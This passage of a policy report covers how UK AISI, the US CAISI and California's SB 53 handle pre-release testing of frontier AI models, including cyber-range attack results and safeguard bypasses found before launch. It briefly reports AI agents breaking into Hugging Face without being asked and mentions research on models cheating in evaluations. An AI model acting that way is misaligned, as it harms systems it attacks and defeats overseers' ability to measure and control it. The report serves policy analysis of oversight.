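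Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 60%. The comparison with earlier models is firmer because it also draws on the number of steps completed. Such comparisons are one advantage of a government evaluator, as the institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and can compare models from rival companies on the same tasks.

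The institute's simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. Because of the test's limits, the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

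The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so the failure shows little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. Its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expected it would have done better with a larger token budget.

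The results were soon out of date. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

The published account does not specify what level of access the institute had. Mythos Preview carried out attacks when told to, so refusals evidently did not hinder the testing much, but it is unclear whether the institute had a helpful-only version or one that accepted the task because it was a test. The institute does not report using the model's internals or its chain of thought.

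The evaluation came before any general release, because there was none in April. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that the institute had early access, but neither account says when that access began. Six days would be short for all this work but not impossible, so the evaluators may or may not have started before the announcement. There is no public evidence that their results influenced Anthropic's decision to hold the model back.

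### Whether the institute can affect a release

UK AISI advises developers and ministers but does not approve models. Its most direct influence comes from finding faults that developers then fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, and its red team told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it reports and then respond to it. Developers have their own reason to do this, since they don't want a new product's safeguards to fail soon after release.

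This works less well when a developer doesn't think a fault is serious enough to delay a launch. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister answered that the institute had tested both models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, but she neither confirmed nor denied the peer's account. Anthropic may also have fixed some of the faults before the launch, so the exchange does not prove that it ignored the institute.

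By then, neither model was available anywhere. The US government had used its legal powers to make Anthropic cut off access, with less than 90 minutes' notice according to one peer. The UK government had known about the models' risks before the launch but could only give advice.

The institute seems to have more influence over government policy than over any particular model launch. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), which briefed Parliament on recent incidents, cited the institute's measurements of cyber capabilities. In November the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham then made AI safety a priority for Britain's G20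 presidency in 2027.

### The case for voluntary access

The main argument for the voluntary arrangement is trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. A developer may well be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who can't fine it. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test models that represent large jumps in capability.

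Another advantage of an informal arrangement is that it can move faster than a formal investigation. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, while the EU's AI Office, which has much stronger powers, had yet to announce an evaluation by early December. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, since it was gathering evidence about legal compliance.

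Defenders can also point to the institute's security expertise. It recruits from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director in May 2026 had worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It can also share findings with officials who know about current threats. Few private evaluators could match that. These strengths support having a government evaluator, but the same people could do the same work under a law that required developers to cooperate.

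### The case for a statute

The case for a law grew stronger during 2026. In September, after its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill would cover far more than tests of frontier models.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI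 Safety and Security Bill*.

A separate regulator would largely resolve the Tony Blair Institute's objection, because UK AISI could supply the technical evidence without issuing orders itself. Developers would still know that its findings might lead to an order, so they could become somewhat less candid than they are now. That seems acceptable if the alternative is that a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

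A law would not have solved every problem described here. If it applied only to models offered in the UK, it could have covered Claude 3 but probably not Mythos 5.1, which was available only to organisations in the US. A developer could also face a British duty to share a model and an American request to withhold it, and might then launch later in the UK or not at all. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is smaller.

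### The government's position

The government has changed its position on legislation more than once. In its response to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, it agreed that AI needed its own law and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so even that plan might not have required developers to hand over their models.

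In April 2026, however, Narayan wrote that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which in practice means by existing regulators for health, finance and other sectors. In July he told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

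On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government planned to amend a cyber security bill already before Parliament so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her criticism was fair with regard to testing, because incident reporting does not provide access to models before release.

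Burnham told MPs on 30 November that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He therefore asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Developers can decline the offer.

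## Pre-release testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

American developers also let their government test their models by agreement, though no law requires it. Unlike the British government, the US government has shown that it can force a model off the market. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, shortly after helping to test the model's safeguards.

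### The 2024 agreements and the joint tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the companies to research ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with UK AISI.

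NIST did not define a "major" model, announce a minimum testing period, or specify whether the institute would see anything beyond a model's answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

The first published results concerned an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. This was less than eight weeks after the memorandum, so the US testers had at most that long to work under it. UK AISI also tested the model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", and that only the US results covered biology. The other subjects were cyber capabilities, software development and the model's safeguards.

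The American team used a language model to grade its safeguard tests (NIST, 2024). Automatic grading lets a small team score many attempts quickly, but the grader can make mistakes.

The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic may have received them earlier, but customers could not use them to decide at launch whether to trust the model. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed later in 2024.

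### From safety to national security

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). A week earlier he had told an awards ceremony that people needed somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

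The new mandate kept voluntary agreements with developers and put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with cyber, biological and chemical dangers as the main examples. It also added work on foreign models, including searching them for backdoors. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie said that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

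The evidence so far on pre-release testing supports MacKenzie. In September 2025, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These classifiers are filters that detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Repeated testing is more useful to a developer than one test at the end because it shows whether a fix has worked. Anthropic says the institutes' findings helped it strengthen its defences, though it had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

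CAISI's mandate also requires it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with the role of a neutral tester. The EU Code could easily fit that description. CAISI does not depend financially on the companies it tests, but it is supposed to defend them against foreign rules, and it works for a department that wants them to succeed.

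### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new mandate. The five agreements cover joint research and evaluation before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. This is probably close to the helpful-only access that the EU Code mentions, although "frequently" implies that some tests happen without it. NIST does not mention activations, fine-tuning or chains of thought, so it is unclear whether the tests reach the higher levels of access.

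The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use information that a private firm could not see, such as details of a weapon design or an enemy's hacking methods. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so another agency presumably leads the classified ones.

By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable pace for an institute with far less money than UK AISI. The figure is hard to compare with UK AISI's total because UK AISI counts models, and one model can go through several evaluations. NIST also does not say how many of CAISI's evaluations took place before release.

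The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and NIST has its own copy of the announcement. But outsiders get almost everything they know about the arrangements from such announcements.

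NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements do not include the text of any agreement. They omit how much notice a company must give before a launch, how either side can withdraw, and who decides what CAISI may publish. There is no public list of the 40 evaluations either. Readers therefore can't tell whether CAISI tested a particular model unless the developer or the government discloses it.

CAISI is more open about Chinese models. In 2026 it published findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI could test them without the developers' consent and had no developer secrets to protect.

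### The executive order of June 2026

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April alarmed officials in Washington and led the administration to consider a larger role in testing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft executive order would have required vetting before release. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing in May because he worried it would weaken the American lead over China.

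He signed a milder version on 2 June. It required officials to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days, by 1 August. The scheme is separate from CAISI's agreements and differs from them in several ways (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

| | CAISI's agreements | Scheme under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with NIST consulted |
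| Models covered | New models from companies with an agreement | Models above a classified threshold set by the NSA's director |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Time for testing | No published minimum | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Duty to take part | None announced | None |

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), a report from NPR, describes the 30 days as coming before public release. But under the order, they come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, which can be much earlier than public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and under the order the government would have received it before they did.

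Thirty days is about 21 business days, roughly the period the EU Code gives as an example of enough time. But the order sets 30 days as the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had lobbied against the earlier draft, calling the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He is probably right that more companies will take part if testing doesn't delay them. But a test designed never to delay a launch leaves little time to fix the problems it finds.

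Sacks also expected the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities, not to each new version. This limit resembles the EU Code's exception for similarly safe models, but the Code's conditions are public. Outsiders can't check a classified threshold, and a model that was much better at biology but no better at hacking could stay below it.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

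Under the agreements, CAISI can report a problem to the developer, and NIST expects the exchange to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Nothing in NIST's announcements suggests that CAISI can delay a launch, though the events of June 2026 show what other parts of the government can do.

Anthropic reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private evaluators spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The company says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

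At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it had reviewed a demonstration. In the company's view, the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

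The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Some trusted partners in cyber defence had already regained access to Mythos 5. Lutnick set conditions and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

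Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the government overreacted, since most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which lost sales. But it is fairly clear that weeks of government testing did not protect Anthropic from an order to withdraw the model, and that the government could give that order without relying on any testing agreement. A developer that refuses CAISI testing could therefore still receive such an order.

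The order of 2 June does not remove this power. It states that its testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release, but it does not forbid them. Another section preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The government may therefore also be able to use export controls before a launch if it learns of a danger in time, though a developer might challenge that in court.

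Developers now have reasons both to cooperate with CAISI and to be wary of it. If CAISI finds a weakness early, the company can fix it before other officials hear of it and react more harshly. But Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, also set the conditions for Fable's return, so a company that shows CAISI an unfinished model is showing it to a department that can restrict that model. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to keep UK AISI separate from any regulator for much the same reason.

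### How voluntary the agreements are

A company can presumably leave its agreement, since the 2024 memoranda were not binding and NIST has announced no penalty. But a large developer may hesitate to refuse the government. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the June order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported.

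The White House's request in September that developers withhold new models from UK AISI is another example of informal pressure. Such pressure can secure access to models without a law, but it is a poor substitute for one because it depends on how officials regard a company as well as on how dangerous its models are. A company with few federal customers also has less reason to comply.

The agreements also depend on who is president, though perhaps less than expected. The institute was set up after a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in his first week back in office. The institute survived and continued its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on new terms. In September 2026 Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI therefore became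 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its tasks hardly changed.

The testing has continued through one change of government and two changes of name, but its purpose has been less stable. Without a vote in Congress, a future secretary could widen the mandate again, narrow it further or stop the tests.

### Attempts to make testing compulsory

In late November 2026, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still described the agreements with developers as voluntary. The White House Accord, which several of the same companies signed in September, is voluntary too.

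In June, members of Congress from both parties circulated a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). For outside evaluation, this trade would be worthwhile only if the federal rules included testing at least as demanding as the state duties they replaced. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, which is a different aim from testing the systems that companies release. The penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

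In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so any proposal for compulsory testing might not arrive until early February 2027.

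CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement (listed in NIST's news). The government could refuse to buy models that CAISI had not tested, without a new law to regulate the whole industry. But this would work only on companies that want federal customers, and a check at the time of purchase can come long after a model's public release.

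### Fewer risks, more companies

The number of companies with announced agreements rose from two in 2024 to five in 2026. The addition of xAI matters most for coverage, because xAI had much less of a record of outside testing than Google. Neither announcement included Meta.

Over the same period, the official list of risks became shorter. The 2024 agreements were meant to support research "across a range of risk areas", while CAISI now focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The EU Code also requires signatories to assess the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

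Leaving out manipulation is easier to defend. A government that tests how chatbots influence opinion invites suspicion that it wants to influence opinion itself. CAISI also has few advantages over academic researchers in this field, whereas for biological weapons and cyberattacks it can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack.

Loss of control is a more serious omission. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no outsider had asked them for help with an attack. A test of what a model can do for a malicious user might have shown that the agents had the necessary hacking skills, but not that they would use them without being asked.

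CAISI's published tasks don't require it to test for loss of control, and the June order doesn't cover that risk. CAISI seems to have noticed this gap. It has published research on how models cheat in evaluations, and by mid-November it had issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The word "such" in its mandate also leaves room for risks beyond the named ones.

CAISI's coverage of more developers is probably worth more than what it lost when its mandate narrowed. The old institute had a broader mandate but agreements with only two developers, both of which already worked with several outside evaluators. A cyber or biological test of a model from a third or fourth company can reveal a danger that nobody outside that company would otherwise have looked for. The wider coverage is worth more only as long as private evaluators or UK AISI test for the risks that CAISI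 leaves out, which also requires the developers' consent.

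## California's SB 53: disclosing the role of third-party evaluators

SB 53 legally requires the largest developers to describe their approach to outside evaluation, and then to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It does not give those evaluators a right to test models.

### What a developer must disclose

Only large frontier developers have duties concerning evaluators. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must also publish a transparency report, but the report need only cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

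Under section 22757.12(a)(5), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

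- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list omits harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers. It arguably also omits a model that merely helps a human hacker, so a company might not have to report an outside test of that ability.

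Section 22757.12(c)(2)(C) applies to individual models. The transparency report due before or at deployment must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which can be zero. Under the framework clause, a company that relies on its own staff can describe that as its approach, although one could argue that the clause's reference to "using" third parties presumes some use of them. Nothing else in the Act requires an outside test.

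A developer can also disclose very little about a test that did take place. The Act doesn't define a third-party evaluator or require one to be independent, and the developer doesn't have to name evaluators or say what access they had or for how many days. A bare mention of "third-party external testers", like the one Google added to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in 2025, might fall short because it doesn't give the extent of their involvement, though one more sentence describing it would probably be enough.

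The developer must publish a summary of the results of risk assessments conducted under its framework. This summary should include outside evaluators' results if the framework makes their tests part of the assessment. Otherwise, the developer can arguably leave those results out, as long as the omission does not make the rest of the report misleading.

Even this thin disclosure gives the public information that the EU Code does not. A signatory of the Code does not have to tell anyone except the AI Office that a model had no outside testing. If the same company deploys the model under SB 53, it has to publish that no third party was involved. Readers can then infer that the company either relied on one of the Code's exceptions or broke its commitment.

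### When the report is due

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes providing the model for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. Without this exclusion, giving an unreleased model to METR or CAISI would count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish a report on the involvement of third-party evaluators before they had started work.

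The words "primary purpose" limit the exclusion. A company that gives a model to 50 business customers and asks for feedback would struggle to call this an evaluation if the customers mainly use the model for their own work. A release to selected organisations can therefore trigger the report well before the public gets access.

SB 53 does not count internal use as deployment, so a developer can run a model internally for months without publishing anything about evaluators. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 does not require them to mention outside evaluators.

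### How a promise of outside testing becomes enforceable

A large developer must comply with its own published framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Together these rules can make a voluntary promise legally binding.

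Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, promises in its framework that before every major release an independent evaluator will spend 15 business days testing whether a helpful-only version of the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Alder falls behind schedule and releases its next model without the test. If Alder admits this in its transparency report, the report is accurate, but Alder has still broken its framework and has published evidence of the violation. If Alder claims in the report that the test took place, it has committed a second violation by making a false statement. A vague line about working "with leading external evaluators" would also be risky, because readers would assume that it referred to this model.

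Birch states in its framework that its own staff assess catastrophic risks and that it does not use third parties, and it repeats in each transparency report that none were involved. Birch has broken no rule on evaluators, and it is legally safer than Alder even if Alder tests its models more thoroughly. The Act sets no standard for how good an assessment has to be.

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little, or to qualify its promises with words like OpenAI's "when available and feasible". To penalise a company for skipping a test promised in those terms, the state would have to show that a suitable evaluator was available and the test was feasible. The law's defenders can answer that Birch must publish an embarrassing admission with every release, which gives it some reason to do better. The strength of that reason depends on whether customers, journalists and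 legislators read the reports.

Alder could also have dropped the promise before the release, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It is unclear whether Alder could drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. But the transparency report would still be due at release, and Alder could hardly describe its compliance honestly without mentioning the change.

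The compliance rule doesn't make promises binding if they appear only outside a company's framework, so it would cover the pledges by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to give evaluators employee-like access only if their companies added them to their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post that exaggerated what evaluators had done. But a sincere promise that a company later abandons is not obviously a false statement.

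#### Penalties and redactions

Penalties apply only to large frontier developers and depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations. If Alder skipped promised tests for three different risks, the state might claim three penalties or one.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion a year, while the EU's maximum is 3%. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the fine would be no higher than the cost of the audit, and a delayed launch could cost far more than either. A company that cared only about money might reasonably skip the test and pay the fine. For most developers, the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a larger deterrent than the fine.

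Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An evaluator cannot, even if a developer promised to use it and didn't. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. These employees are among the people most likely to know whether an outside test took place.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer would struggle to show that it needed to hide the fact that an evaluator was involved, except perhaps when a government agency had run a classified test. The Act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly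 conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreements count as contracts and forbid companies to mention certain tests, Californians may never learn of those tests.

### How the audit requirement disappeared

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then commissioned a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In its June 2025 report, the group called third-party risk assessment "essential", because outsiders are more numerous and diverse than a company's own testers and have no commercial ties to it.

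The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the bill once required more. The 8 July version already included detailed duties to disclose evaluators' access and any restrictions on them. On 16 July the committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030.

| | Bill with the July 2025 amendments | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' access | Publish the time and extent of access before deployment | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
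| Independence | State whether they were independent | No requirement |
| Restrictions on evaluators | Publish any limits on the test or on what they may disclose | No requirement |
| Warnings from evaluators | No contract may stop them reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the attorney general | Protection for certain employees of the developer only |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2030 | None |
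| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent, danger and repetition | $1 million per violation |

The auditor would have checked whether a company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, without testing the company's models. It would have used all the documents produced under the law and any other material reasonably necessary. It would also have reported any passage of the protocol too unclear to show whether the company had complied, a useful remedy for vague phrases like "when available and feasible". It would have sent a high-level summary to the attorney general within 30 days.

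The committee argued that nobody would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It also cited energy companies, which had privately documented the harm their products might do, and argued that independent audits at the time could have changed the course of the climate crisis. It acknowledged complaints that there were few qualified AI auditors, no settled evaluation standards and barriers to accessing models. It responded by delaying the duty until 2030 to give companies and auditors four years to prepare.

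The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the July bill unless the legislature amended it. They wanted existing model cards to replace the new transparency report, and the cards would only have to outline the evaluations and mention any outside assessments. They warned that detailed disclosures could help attackers, and compared publishing them to a bank posting the positions of its security cameras online. Chamber of Progress, another industry association, feared that the reports would expose business strategies.

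The bill no longer required audits when it returned to the committee in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a later analysis with the same title, says the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and lists the removal of the audits and the higher revenue threshold among the changes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on 2 and 5 September, so the audits must have been removed in one of those rounds. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8.

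Industry got most of what it had asked for on outside evaluation. A developer can put its disclosures in a system card or model card, and a summary is enough. The shortage of auditors was a fair objection to requiring audits immediately, but a weaker one to requiring them from 2030. It was not a reason to oppose disclosing evaluators' access, since a company without evaluators could have said it had none. Security is not a reason either, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a tester had ten days or that a contract barred her from publishing.

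The loss of the rule on evaluators' contracts got less attention but may matter as much. A developer can make an evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement, and the Act no longer overrides that agreement when the evaluator wants to warn the attorney general that a transparency report is false. An evaluator can still use the public channel at the Office of Emergency Services to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but skipped tests and misleading reports don't count as such incidents.

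### The first year

On 10 February, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. He said a company can adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it when needed, but must not violate the plan or lie about it.

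The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Fortune described an investigation only as possible, and estimated that penalties could run into millions of dollars if the allegations proved accurate. The dropped audits would have been useful here, because an auditor examining OpenAI's safety plan might have flagged any unclear rule before a release depended on it.

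Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January, while regulators around the world were investigating sexualised images produced by the company's chatbot, Grok. That case did not concern catastrophic risk, but it suggests that the office can move quickly against a large developer when the harm is visible. A missing outside test is not visible in this way, so the programme will need people who can read a company's framework closely and compare it with what the company did.

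Some of what companies disclosed about outside testing in 2026 went beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic's June statement on Claude Fable 5, for example, named its government testers, although SB 53 requires no names. But it combined the hours worked by Anthropic's own staff and the outsiders into a single total, so readers could not tell how much of the work the outsiders had done. The October and November announcements about embedded evaluators were more informative. They named the organisations and gave their tasks and, in some cases, their time on site. The companies published these announcements because of their pledges, not SB 53.

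The state's own reports do not have to cover how developers describe their evaluators. By January 2027 California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the Act's definitions. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. Any systematic comparison of how developers describe their evaluators will therefore depend on researchers reading the transparency reports one by one.

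### SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who do the checking. Neither requires a developer to hire them.

SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for applications, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. A designated IVO will report each year on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

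The law is more specific about money than the EU Code. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must also have no operational or management dependence on that company. The Code's wording is very similar, but it also rules out financial dependence. California's law doesn't directly address an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, though the agency could do so in its criteria, since it has to consider whether financial relationships affect an evaluator's judgment.

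Under Section 8898.4, no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework". A more ambitious earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

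Developers do get one incentive to take part. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits may find such an audit worth paying for. But it will still choose the IVO and negotiate the terms, which is the weakness Kalkar and colleagues identified in opt-in schemes.

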